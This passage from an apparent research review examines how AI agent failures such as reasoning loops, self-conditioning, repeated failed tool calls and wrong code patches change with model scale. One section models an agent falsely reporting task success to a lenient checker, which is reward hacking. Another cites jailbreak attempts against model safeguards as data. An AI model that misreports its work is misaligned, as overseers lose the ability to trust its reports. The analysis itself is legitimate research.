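Once the model is 100 times larger, the slow mode accounts for 80% of failures, even though its rate has fallen at every step and approaches zero as the model grows.

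The total is also misleading. Successive tenfold increases in size remove 68%, 50% and then 33% of the remaining failures, so the decline appears to be ending. A curve made of a floor plus a power law fits the totals at the first three sizes perfectly, with a floor of 5.4%. At relative size 1,000, that curve predicts 6.0%, but the actual total is 5.3%, already below the supposed floor. It would take more than 4,000 runs to distinguish 5.3% from 6.0% with any confidence.

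The problem also occurs with real data. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results across successive models. All four, including one that levels off and one that accelerates, fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, raise the possibility of a similar problem in training. If a model's prediction error is a sum of parts that shrink at different speeds, it may be unclear which part dominates until training compute has grown by many orders of magnitude.

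Recording the two modes separately removes most of the difficulty in this example, because each forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. But a named failure mode can also be a mixture. "Looping" might include loops caused by an unreadable error message and others caused by the agent forgetting what it has already tried, which could decline at different speeds.

### Skills learned one at a time

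*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible explanation for why failures would decline at different speeds. The researchers assume that a model's abilities consist of separate skills, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. In their theory, a model learns the most frequently useful skills first, and a larger model has room for more of them.

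Rank the skills by how often they are useful, and let the skill at rank $k$ be useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A model with $N$ parameters learns roughly the first $n$ skills, with $n$ proportional to $N$. Its remaining avoidable error comes from all the skills further down the list. Adding up their frequencies gives

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto N^{-\alpha},$$

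where $L$ is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and $L_\infty$ is what would remain if it had learned every skill. The average falls along a smooth power law, although each skill arrives all at once.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks to check that this can happen. Each subtask was to decide whether three particular bits in a string had an odd or even sum, and some subtasks came up far more often than others in training. As the networks grew, the average loss fell smoothly, while most subtasks went from unsolved to solved, each around a particular network size.

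The pattern was less clear in real language models. In the Pythia family, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that this is because predicting most tokens takes several skills. They acknowledge that learning might instead be gradual, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise because they had only one training run per size.

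If a failure mode comes from a single missing skill, the theory predicts that its rate will stay flat as models grow, then fall sharply. The fall comes at a larger model size if the skill was less often useful in training. With the exponent measured for Pythia, about 0.083, a skill that is useful a tenth as often needs a model about eight times larger. Checking for a backup before deleting a folder may be one of these rarely useful skills, since predicting training text seldom requires it. A failure mode that comes from many missing skills should decline gradually.

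In Fan and colleagues' Nemotron-3 runs with a written plan, the plateau ended at the largest model size. This is the shape the theory predicts for a single skill, but three sizes are too few to confirm the theory.

It would count against the quantization model if a failure that clearly depends on one skill declined smoothly across many closely spaced model sizes, with several training runs at each. If larger models regularly lacked skills that smaller ones had, that would also be hard to reconcile with the theory, in which scale only adds skills. But unless someone can independently count the skills behind a failure, a defender of the theory can explain any smooth decline by saying that the failure involved many skills.

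### Tasks of very unequal difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues get a slow average from something simpler. They studied what happens when a model makes repeated attempts at each problem and only one has to succeed. If it solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is

$$(1 - p_i)^k,$$

which shrinks exponentially. Yet earlier studies had found that the average over many problems often improves much more slowly, along a power law.

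This happens because a few problems have a tiny chance $p_i$ of being solved on each attempt. If every problem had a 50% chance per attempt, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine attempts. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved fraction after $k$ attempts would be $1/(k+1)$, which is 10% after nine attempts and still 1% after 99. The easy problems are solved quickly, so the average comes to depend on the hardest ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the distribution of success chances follows a power law near zero.

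They confirmed the exponential decline for individual items, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts that attackers used to try to get past models' safeguards. Llama 3 8B was an exception that also supports the explanation. The attacks on it succeeded for every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible cases, and the average improved faster than a power law.

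This result is about attempts, so applying it to model size requires the extra assumption that each task's failure rate falls exponentially as models grow, but at very different speeds. A single failure mode would then decline more and more slowly overall, even though it declined at a steady pace on each task, because its remaining cases would be concentrated in the few tasks where it declines slowest. For example, loops might disappear everywhere except on a few websites with unusual date pickers.

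Researchers can check this by running the same tasks many times with models of several sizes. If the remaining loops are spread evenly over the tasks, unequal difficulty can't have slowed the decline. If they are concentrated in a few tasks, researchers then need to check whether the loop rate on those tasks is still falling as models grow. A task whose rate has levelled off above zero contributes to a real floor in the overall rate.

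The same data would help distinguish this account from the quantization model, in which failures on a task that needs one skill stay common and then drop suddenly. Under this account, failures fall steadily on every task, quickly on some and very slowly on others. An average over the whole benchmark could look the same under both.

### Why a failure might never disappear

In both accounts every failure could eventually vanish. For a true floor, something has to prevent even an arbitrarily large model from doing better.

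One such obstacle is missing information. Suppose a user asks an agent to publish a page in "the repository", but two repositories are equally likely and nothing on the computer shows which one the user meant. The agent will choose wrongly half the time, however large the model is. In general, the lowest possible error rate is 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer, given everything the agent can find out. If 8% of tasks contained an even choice like this one, 4% of all runs would fail from this cause alone. This minimum depends on the harness as well as the model, and it disappears if the harness lets the agent ask the user a question and the agent does so. Faulty tests can also create a minimum error rate.

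An ambiguous goal can cause failures even when the agent knows every fact about the computer. Suppose 70% of users who ask an agent to "clean up this folder" want old log files deleted and the other 30% don't. An agent that always deletes them is wrong for 30% of these users, and the error is unrecoverable if the logs have no backup. A more capable agent might infer from past requests what a particular user wants. Greater capability can't help when the user hasn't decided, or when a benchmark accepts only one of two reasonable readings.

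A training objective that rewards the failure is more troubling, because scale may make things worse. In reinforcement learning, training makes a behaviour more likely if it earns a reward. Say that an agent hasn't finished its task and can either admit this, for a reward of 0, or report success. An automatic checker accepts the false report with probability $q$ and pays a reward of 1; otherwise the agent pays a penalty $c$. Lying earns more on average whenever

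$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

False reports that carry no penalty earn reward on average if the checker ever accepts one. If the penalty is as large as the reward, they do so only if the checker accepts more than half. When false reports earn reward on average, a larger model has no incentive to report honestly. It may also find the checker's weaknesses more often, in which case the rate of false reports will rise with scale.

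Researchers can test for each of these obstacles without building a larger model, by supplying the missing fact, spelling out the goal, or retraining the same model with a stricter checker. If the failure rate stays the same after one of these changes, the corresponding obstacle was not keeping it high.

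## Experiments that vary model size on controlled tasks

Real tasks mix many causes of failure. To study one cause at a time, researchers build artificial tasks in which they control what the model knows and what goes wrong, then test models of several sizes on them. These tasks are far simpler than most agents' work, so they are more useful for learning how a failure arises than how common it is.

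### Errors that lead to more errors

The horizon formula assumes that a model is equally accurate at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that takes almost no skill and requires no planning or recall of facts from training. They gave the model a dictionary pairing 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

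The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion, all with thinking turned off. Every model except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, and the gains showed no sign of slowing, though the researchers did not fit a curve because they had tested so few sizes. Larger models also did better when thinking was turned on and each turn contained ten words. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

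Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. To test whether the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it caused the decline, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen fraction of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

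With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, so length alone did some harm. Larger models lost less accuracy this way, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) lost almost none. But wrong answers in the record lowered accuracy further in models of every size, and the effect grew with the number of wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for this tendency of a model's past errors to make new errors more likely. They suspect it comes from training models to continue text plausibly, since another wrong total is a plausible continuation of a list of wrong totals. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in text, so they could be even more susceptible. The researchers write in one caption that self-conditioning grows with size, but in the main text they claim only that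 size doesn't reduce it.

With thinking on, self-conditioning disappeared, and the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which the experiment can't separate. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the text, or the models may have approached each turn afresh because the software deleted the thinking from earlier turns. Asking Gemma3 to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, but that test is less conclusive because the researchers had to generate its earlier reasoning with a program. Telling models to recheck the total every turn didn't solve the problem either. Gemma3 improved at first but filled its context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the recheck.

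Larger models can last longer in this test even if self-conditioning doesn't improve, because a run lasts only until its first mistake, and until then the record contains no mistakes to imitate. Self-conditioning matters more for agents, which usually carry on after a mistake. A larger agent can make its first mistake less often but do almost as badly after it. Suppose that a model errs on 1% of turns while its record contains no errors and on 10% once it contains one (the figures are invented). Over 100 turns, 37% of runs will contain no errors, and the others will contain 6.8 on average. If a larger model lowers the first rate to 0.5% but leaves the second at 10%, 61% of runs will contain no errors, but the others will still contain 6.4 on average.

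The evidence that this happens to agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But because nobody edited the histories of these runs, the repetition could have another cause, such as an agent misunderstanding its task at the start.

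### How a model gets stuck in a loop

Self-conditioning makes errors more frequent, but it doesn't explain why a model would write the same sentence hundreds of times. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied loops in the reasoning that models write while solving problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

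Most of the models were made by *distillation*, which trains a smaller "student" model on text generated by a "teacher" model. The table gives the percentage of responses at temperature 0 that contained a loop, by a strict rule (the same 30 tokens appear at least 20 times) and a loose one (the same 10 tokens appear at least 10 times).

| Model | Parameters | Loops, strict rule | Loops, loose rule |
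|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% | 49% |

Looping falls with size in both groups, but how steeply depends on the detector. The smallest OpenThinker3 looped 7.5 times as often as its teacher by the strict rule, but only 1.7 times as often by the loose one. When the researchers read responses that only the loose rule had flagged, nearly all were harmless, such as those repeating an algebraic expression the model needed many times. As with the phone agents' scrolling, false positives had hidden most of the improvement.

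Training seems to affect looping at least as much as size does. OpenThinker3 with 1.5 billion parameters looped less often than R1-Distill-Qwen with 32 billion. Some models trained only to follow instructions hardly looped, while reasoning models from the same families looped heavily. Further reinforcement learning made little difference in the one pair that allowed a comparison, Phi-4-reasoning (43%) and Phi-4-reasoning-plus (45%).

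Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first involves a step that is hard to learn. Suppose a model is partway through a proof. At such points in its training text, the writer takes the next useful step with probability $1-p$ and restates an earlier fact with probability $p$. Restating is easy to learn because it works the same way everywhere, but the useful step depends on the situation. Suppose there are $n$ equally common situations, each with its own useful step, and the model can't tell them apart.

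Training pushes the model to match the frequencies in the text. Each useful step is the right one in only $1/n$ of the situations, so the model learns

$$P(\text{restate}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each useful step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

If $p$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 5, a model that can't tell the situations apart restates the fact with probability 0.3 and takes each useful step with probability 0.14. A model that could tell them apart would take the right step with probability 0.7. At temperature 0, the first model restates the fact because that is its most likely step. Its situation is then roughly unchanged, so it restates the fact again.

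Restating is the most likely action whenever $n$ is larger than $(1-p)/p$. With $p$ at 0.3, this takes three indistinguishable situations, and with $p$ at 0.1 it takes ten. This could explain why larger models loop less, since a model that can distinguish more situations faces a smaller $n$. The inequality also implies that at temperature 0 a loop at any single decision should disappear abruptly. If $p$ is 0.3, a model that improves from $n = 20$ to $n = 4$ will still get stuck, but one that reaches $n = 2$ will not. As in the quantization model, many such thresholds could add up to a gradual decline in looping.

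To test the mechanism, the researchers trained a small model with about 85 million parameters to walk through a graph. The start led to a junction with five paths, one of which led to the goal. The walks in the training data moved towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start the other 30%. The model learned everything except which path to take. At temperature 0 it often shuttled between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5.5% of runs, whereas choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the right one easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

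A higher temperature breaks such loops because the model sometimes picks a less likely step, but the model still gives the right step too little probability. In a version of the task whose training walks also explored wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

The other mechanism can cause loops even when no step is hard. In another set of training walks, all five paths were equally likely at the junction, and a walk that ended in the wrong place went back to the start and tried again. The trained model should have given each path a probability of 20%, but it gave some slightly more, and the same path ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable path, however small its lead, so it kept going down the same wrong path. It reached the goal in 44% of runs, compared with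 about 99% at higher temperatures. Self-conditioning can't be the whole explanation, because the second-ranked path also tended to stay second, although the model never took it. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried paths eliminated the loops.

However a loop starts, real models become more likely to continue it the longer it goes on. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect in the graph task with training data in which just 0.1% of the examples were loops.

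The graph results are less closely tied to real models, but one case fits the hard-step account well. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a problem about pairs of letters and kept restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model continue from there. The student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. In continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7, a judge model found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 and in one of the student's.

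Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception, apparently because they often solved the problem and then got stuck announcing the answer, which happens more often when the problem is easy. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that for any model, however large, some problems may be hard enough to make it loop. If so, the loop rate could approach zero on a fixed set of tasks and still stay steady in actual use, because people give stronger models harder work.

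### Repeating a call that has just failed

When a tool call fails, an agent gets an error message, whereas a model looping in its own reasoning gets no outside signal that anything is wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured whether the error message makes small models less likely to repeat the failed call.

The test used a simulated office with twelve tools for things such as files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan broke correct tool calls in fixed ways, such as dropping a required argument, so that every model faced the same failed calls. Gumaan then computed the probability that a model would write each broken call, first without the failed attempt in the transcript and then with the call and its error message included. Six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters all became more likely to write the call after seeing it fail.

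The increase could come from the error message or from the mere presence of the call, which a model may copy. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the runtime had recorded the call. Across all the models, the call's presence accounted for 83% of the increase. SmolLM2 is the only family with several sizes:

| SmolLM2 model | 135 million | 360 million | 1.7 billion |
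|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the failed call among four candidate calls, before the failure | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| The same, after the failure | 88% | 75% | 48% |
| Failures after which the model's most likely next action is an exact repeat | 43% | 41% | 27% |
| Rise in log-probability from the call's presence | 21.7 | 16.1 | 11.7 |
| Further rise from the error message | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The larger models copied less, but they did not make better use of the error message. At all three sizes, the message slightly encouraged repetition, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, on repairing short programs, error messages pushed the two smaller SmolLM2 models away from the failed program, but far too weakly to outweigh their tendency to copy it.

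Other families again show that size alone doesn't determine the effect. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B are both smaller than the largest SmolLM2, but an exact repeat was never their most likely next action. Gumaan writes that the effect shrinks with size "within every family", but the only evidence for this comes from SmolLM2. A straight line through all six models would put the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rightly warns against relying on it.

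Changes to the harness had large effects. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks at temperature 0 and counted how many of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed one:

| What the harness does after a failed call | Exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
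| Blocks the model from writing the same call again | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

With only 24 tasks, the differences in the middle of the table could be chance, but repetition clearly fell with blocking and rose with deletion. Deleting the attempt puts the model back in the same situation that produced the mistake, and at temperature 0 it makes the mistake again. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy in the running-sum task by showing the model only its most recent turns, but each turn in that task brought a new word, so the model never faced the same situation twice.

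Blocking eliminated most of the repeats, but the model solved no additional tasks because it often didn't produce a better action. In one run, it kept making the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

### When a tool stops working

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can find another way to solve a problem when their call is correct but the tool is broken. The agents answered 830 questions by searching a library of 4,450 database functions. Every question had at least two solutions that shared no functions. As soon as an agent tried a function that belonged to a solution, the harness disabled that function and returned a message saying that it was unavailable and that the agent should try another. The rest of the library kept working.

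| Model | Correct, all functions working | Correct, one disabled | Points lost (calculated) | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 30.3 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 22.1 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 25.1 | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 28.8 | 44.9% |

Wang and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the researchers conclude that they were no more resilient to the disruption. They don't define resilience, and the comparison can change depending on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a fraction of original accuracy. In their table, Llama 3.1 70B lost the fewest percentage points of the five models but tied for the largest fractional loss. A larger model that starts out more accurate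 can easily lose more points but a smaller fraction.

The size comparison appears only as a chart, without the figures. The chart supports the claim that models of every size did worse after a function failed, but it doesn't establish whether the fraction of performance lost stayed level or shrank a little as models grew. The researchers write elsewhere that resilience "benefits weakly from model scaling".

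Much of the loss also seems to come from failed searches rather than an inability to change plans. When the prompt contained just the three functions relevant to the question, disabling one barely hurt Qwen 2.5. The loss grew as the researchers added irrelevant functions. In 53% to 66% of each model's failures with the full library, the right function never appeared in the search results. A larger model that writes better search queries might therefore recover better. Wang and colleagues didn't test thinking models in detail, because of the cost.

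*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a related problem. It gives agents 28 tools with meaningless names and no descriptions, so they have to learn by trial what each tool does. Each episode has five tasks. It isn't a controlled study of size, and its one clean comparison of sizes, between two GPT-OSS models, is uninformative because the scrambled test was too hard for both. With ordinary tool names, the 20-billion-parameter model completed 60% of episodes and the 120-billion-parameter model completed 85%. With scrambled names, neither completed any, and the larger one solved an average of 0.05 tasks per episode.

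The frontier models did much better. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every episode with scrambled names. In a harder version, the names of seven tools changed places before each new task. Sonnet 5 still completed every episode and Gemini completed 90%, but both kept calling tools by names that were no longer valid. Sonnet 5 did so 2.3 times per task, compared with 0.2 times for GPT-OSS 20B. The weaker model made fewer of these calls because it solved no tasks and gave up early, so it had learned few names that could go out of date.

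More thinking helped agents finish. Between the lowest and highest thinking settings, completion in the version with changing names rose from 10% to 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 60% to 100% for Sonnet 5. But more thinking did not lead them to an efficient way to recover. The seven tool names shifted in a ring, so each tool took the next tool's name. An agent that calls the old name for file search and gets a network test can next call the network test's old name. Repeating this finds file search after at most six extra calls, while trying the other names at random takes about 14 on average.

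Toh and colleagues checked whether agents called the next name in the chain within three actions. Sonnet 5 did so in 14.0% of cases at the lowest thinking setting and 14.1% at the highest, not much above the 10.6% expected from random choice. At the highest setting, the number of extra actions it took was 7.5 times the number the shortcut would have needed. This is a gap in reasoning, but calling it a failure would be harsh, because the agents had 100 actions per task and gained nothing by using fewer.

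It is risky to treat every repeated call as a mistake. In another version of the test, valid calls timed out at random 15% of the time, so it often made sense to try again. Sonnet 5 immediately repeated the call after 72% of timeouts, and GPT-OSS 20B never did. A harness that blocked repeated calls, like the one in Gumaan's experiment, would have prevented the correct response.

### Which failures responded to size

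| Failure | Effect of larger size | Effect of thinking or training | Newest or largest models tested for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing accuracy as a correct record grows longer | Clear reduction | Not isolated | Open models from 2025 |
| Self-conditioning | No reduction without thinking | Absent in Qwen3 with thinking on | Open models from 2025 |
| Loops in reasoning at temperature 0 | Clear reduction | Large differences between training recipes | Open models up to 32 billion parameters |
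| Repeating a failed call | Reduction in one family | Large differences between families | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Failing after a tool breaks | No clear reduction in the fraction lost | Not tested in detail | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Missing the shortcut when tools change names | No useful comparison | No improvement with more thinking | Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Size helped most reliably with avoiding problems. Larger models kept the total correct for longer, copied failed calls less and got stuck in their reasoning less often. The evidence that they respond better after something goes wrong is much weaker. When run without thinking, they were still vulnerable to their own past errors, the larger SmolLM2 models made no better use of error messages, and a broken tool reduced accuracy at every model size. These results would fit an uneven decline in failures, in which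 loops become rarer as models grow while recovery improves slowly. But the experiments used different measures, and the two on tool failures didn't test large thinking models.

Thinking may matter more than size for recovery, since it removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate from 10% to 90% when tools changed names. But none of these studies tested self-conditioning on frontier models from 2026, and the Qwen3 result may not carry over to agents. The Qwen3 models' context included their earlier answers but not their earlier thinking. If leaving out the thinking protected them, an agent whose harness keeps old reasoning in the transcript could still be vulnerable. Researchers could check this by planting the same errors in an agent's history and running it twice, once with its earlier reasoning and once without.

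## Labelled runs of software agents

Researchers have labelled thousands of failed runs by programming agents, most of them attempts to repair real bugs in public software. In these runs, strong models seldom get stuck in loops, as the controlled experiments would suggest. When they fail on the most widely used set of Python repairs, they have usually found the right code but changed it incorrectly.

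### Loops become rarer, with exceptions

An early comparison comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read randomly chosen failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a 2024 model that thinks before it acts. They gave each run one label:

| Failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task early | 8 | 16 |
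| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repeated actions fell from 39% of failures with GPT-4 to 6% with o1, a drop unlikely to be due to chance even in samples this small. Because o1 also failed less often overall, its rate of failure from repeated actions must have fallen proportionally more than the share did. Early abandonment roughly doubled as a share of failures, but its rate rose only if o1 failed more than about half as often as GPT-4. The doubling could also be due to chance, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, on which any agent might be more likely to give up.

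In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,016 successful runs, most of them by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model solved 40.2% of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, while Claude solved 58.2% in the same harness, SWE-agent. More than a quarter of the trained model's runs contained a repetitive sequence at least ten steps long, compared with fewer than 4% of Claude's. Learning from a model that rarely loops didn't stop the smaller one from looping, as also happened with OpenThinker3 and its teacher. Some of the difference in looping may come from running the trained model at temperature 0, where loops are most likely.

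Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of these models, and o1 also differs from GPT-4 in how much reasoning it does.

A larger set of labels shows that loops don't simply follow overall ability. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 731 public tasks that were longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per run. GPT-5 then read the last 20 turns of each failed run and chose one failure mode. The shares below are calculated from the published counts. "Stuck reading" means that the agent kept opening and searching files without starting the repair, and "context overflow" means that the transcript became too long for the model to take in.

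| Model | Tasks solved | Stuck reading | Context overflow | Tool errors | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 0.7% | 2% | 70% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 0.9% | 7% | 18% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 19% | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 1.0% | 7% | 39% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 33% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 10% | 1% | 42% | 12% |

The two best models almost never got stuck reading, but neither did GPT-4o, which solved fewer than one task in twenty. GPT-4o usually failed by submitting an incorrect patch, which it did in 72% of its failed runs. Sonnet 4, the third-best model, got stuck the most. Its loops and context overflows may be partly the same problem, since an agent that keeps opening files also fills its context, and the judge had to choose one label.

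The limits probably made Sonnet 4 look worse. It solved 42.7% of the tasks in the main results, for which Deng and colleagues mention the 50-turn limit but no cost limit. Some of the runs counted as endless reading may have been slow preparation that the $2 limit cut short.

These counts are too unreliable to convert into rates. GPT-4o has 789 classified failures on 731 tasks, and only GPT-5's total matches its number of unsolved tasks. The paper's text also gives slightly different shares for Sonnet 4 (35.6% for context overflow and 17.0% for endless reading). These errors don't affect the contrast between Sonnet 4 and the models around it, but they rule out finer comparisons.

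### The right function and the wrong patch

The most detailed evidence on what remains comes from Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*. They analysed 16,758 trajectories from seven models, with 8 to 480 billion parameters where the size is public, in three harnesses. Their method compares each run with the reference patch, the repair that the project's developers made, and asks three questions in order:

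1. Did the agent open at least half of the files that the reference patch changes? If it didn't, the run is a search failure.
2. Did it see at least half of the functions that the patch changes? If it didn't, the run is a reading failure.
3. Did it edit at least half of those functions? If it didn't, the agent edited the wrong place.

A failed run that passes all three checks counts as a wrong patch. The agent worked in the right functions, but its patch didn't pass the tests.

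An agent could repair a bug somewhere else, and the method would then misjudge it. This seems uncommon. In 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved, all the successful models edited exactly the same functions.

Wrong patches made up 64% to 69% of failures for five models run in the SWE-agent harness on SWE-bench Verified. The published counts can also be used to calculate rates over all 500 tasks. The conditional rate below is the fraction of runs that produced a wrong patch, among those that either solved the task or edited the right functions.

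| Model | Tasks solved | Wrong patches, share | Wrong patches, rate | Wrong patches, conditional rate | Search failures, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 68% | 22% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2% | 67% | 25% | 29% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 69% | 22% | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 52.6% | 67% | 31% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.0% | 65% | 32% | 42% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 38% | 27% | 65% | 19% |
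| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 45% | 23% | 64% | 21% |

Between the weakest model and the strongest, search failures drop from 21% of runs to 2%, while wrong patches stay at 22% or 23%. As with patch failures in the Nemotron-3 family, the conditional rate falls, but stronger models reach the right functions far more often. (The figures for Qwen3-8B are minimums, because 181 of its 434 failed runs ended without edits or observations that the program could read.)

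The table mixes models with different training, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size. The closest it comes to a same-family comparison is the two Qwen3-Coder models, whose sizes differ sixteenfold. In SWE-agent, the larger model had 19% fewer wrong patches (125 against 154) and 37% fewer search failures (17 against 27). In a second harness, OpenHands, wrong patches fell more than search failures, by 29% against 21%. There were too few search failures for either gap to mean much, so this pair gives no good reason to think that wrong patches decline more slowly than search failures.

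Whether wrong patches dominate also depends on the tasks and the harness. On PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, wrong patches made up only 21% to 33% of the same five models' failures in SWE-agent. In 58% to 68% of the failures, the agent never saw most of the functions it needed to change. When Qwen3-Coder-480B had only a command line for the Python repairs, its reading failures slightly outnumbered its wrong patches. The claim that strong agents find the code but can't fix it is therefore fair for SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, but doesn't apply much more widely.

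Help with finding the code made only a modest difference in an experiment by Kim and colleagues. They ran GPT-5 again with a message that confirmed when it had opened a file that the reference patch changes. Nobody could do this in real use, because it requires knowing the answer. GPT-5's success rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, so it still failed on more than a quarter of the tasks. Some of those failures may be correct repairs that faulty tests rejected.

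### Good edits that the agent destroys

An agent can produce a wrong patch because it misunderstood the bug, or because it had all or part of the repair and then lost it. Kim and colleagues call the second kind of failure *coherence collapse* and count 363 cases among the 914 wrong patches in the SWE-agent runs, or 40%.

Most of these cases, 266, are what the researchers call "confused thrashing": the agent edits the right file at least three times, but the final patch contains none of those edits. In one run, GPT-5 had to correct how the web framework Django reads two-digit years. It rewrote the relevant lines twice without getting the logic right. Its next two edits failed because the text they were meant to replace had changed. It then gave up on the file and submitted a change to an unrelated part of Django.

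A detector for identical calls would miss this dead end. Thrashing accounts for 10.5% of the wrong patches in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest. Long transcripts may confuse the agent, but thrashing also lengthens runs, and these data can't separate the two effects.

The label is fairly loose. A program assigns it by counting edits and comparing their text with the reference patch, so an agent that tried three sensible repairs with different wording could get it too. When a second researcher labelled 100 wrong patches by hand, agreement with the program was good for the broad classes (a kappa of 0.80). Most of the disagreements were over patches that the researcher labelled as collapse and the program did not.

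In the other 97 cases, the agent had at some point written something that resembled the reference patch. In a repair to the plotting library matplotlib, GPT-5 made the correct change at step 48, then added another edit at step 70 that spoiled it. The median gap between the good edit and the one that spoiled it was only six steps. This happened in about 10% of the wrong patches regardless of how long the run was, so an overfull context is unlikely to be the main cause.

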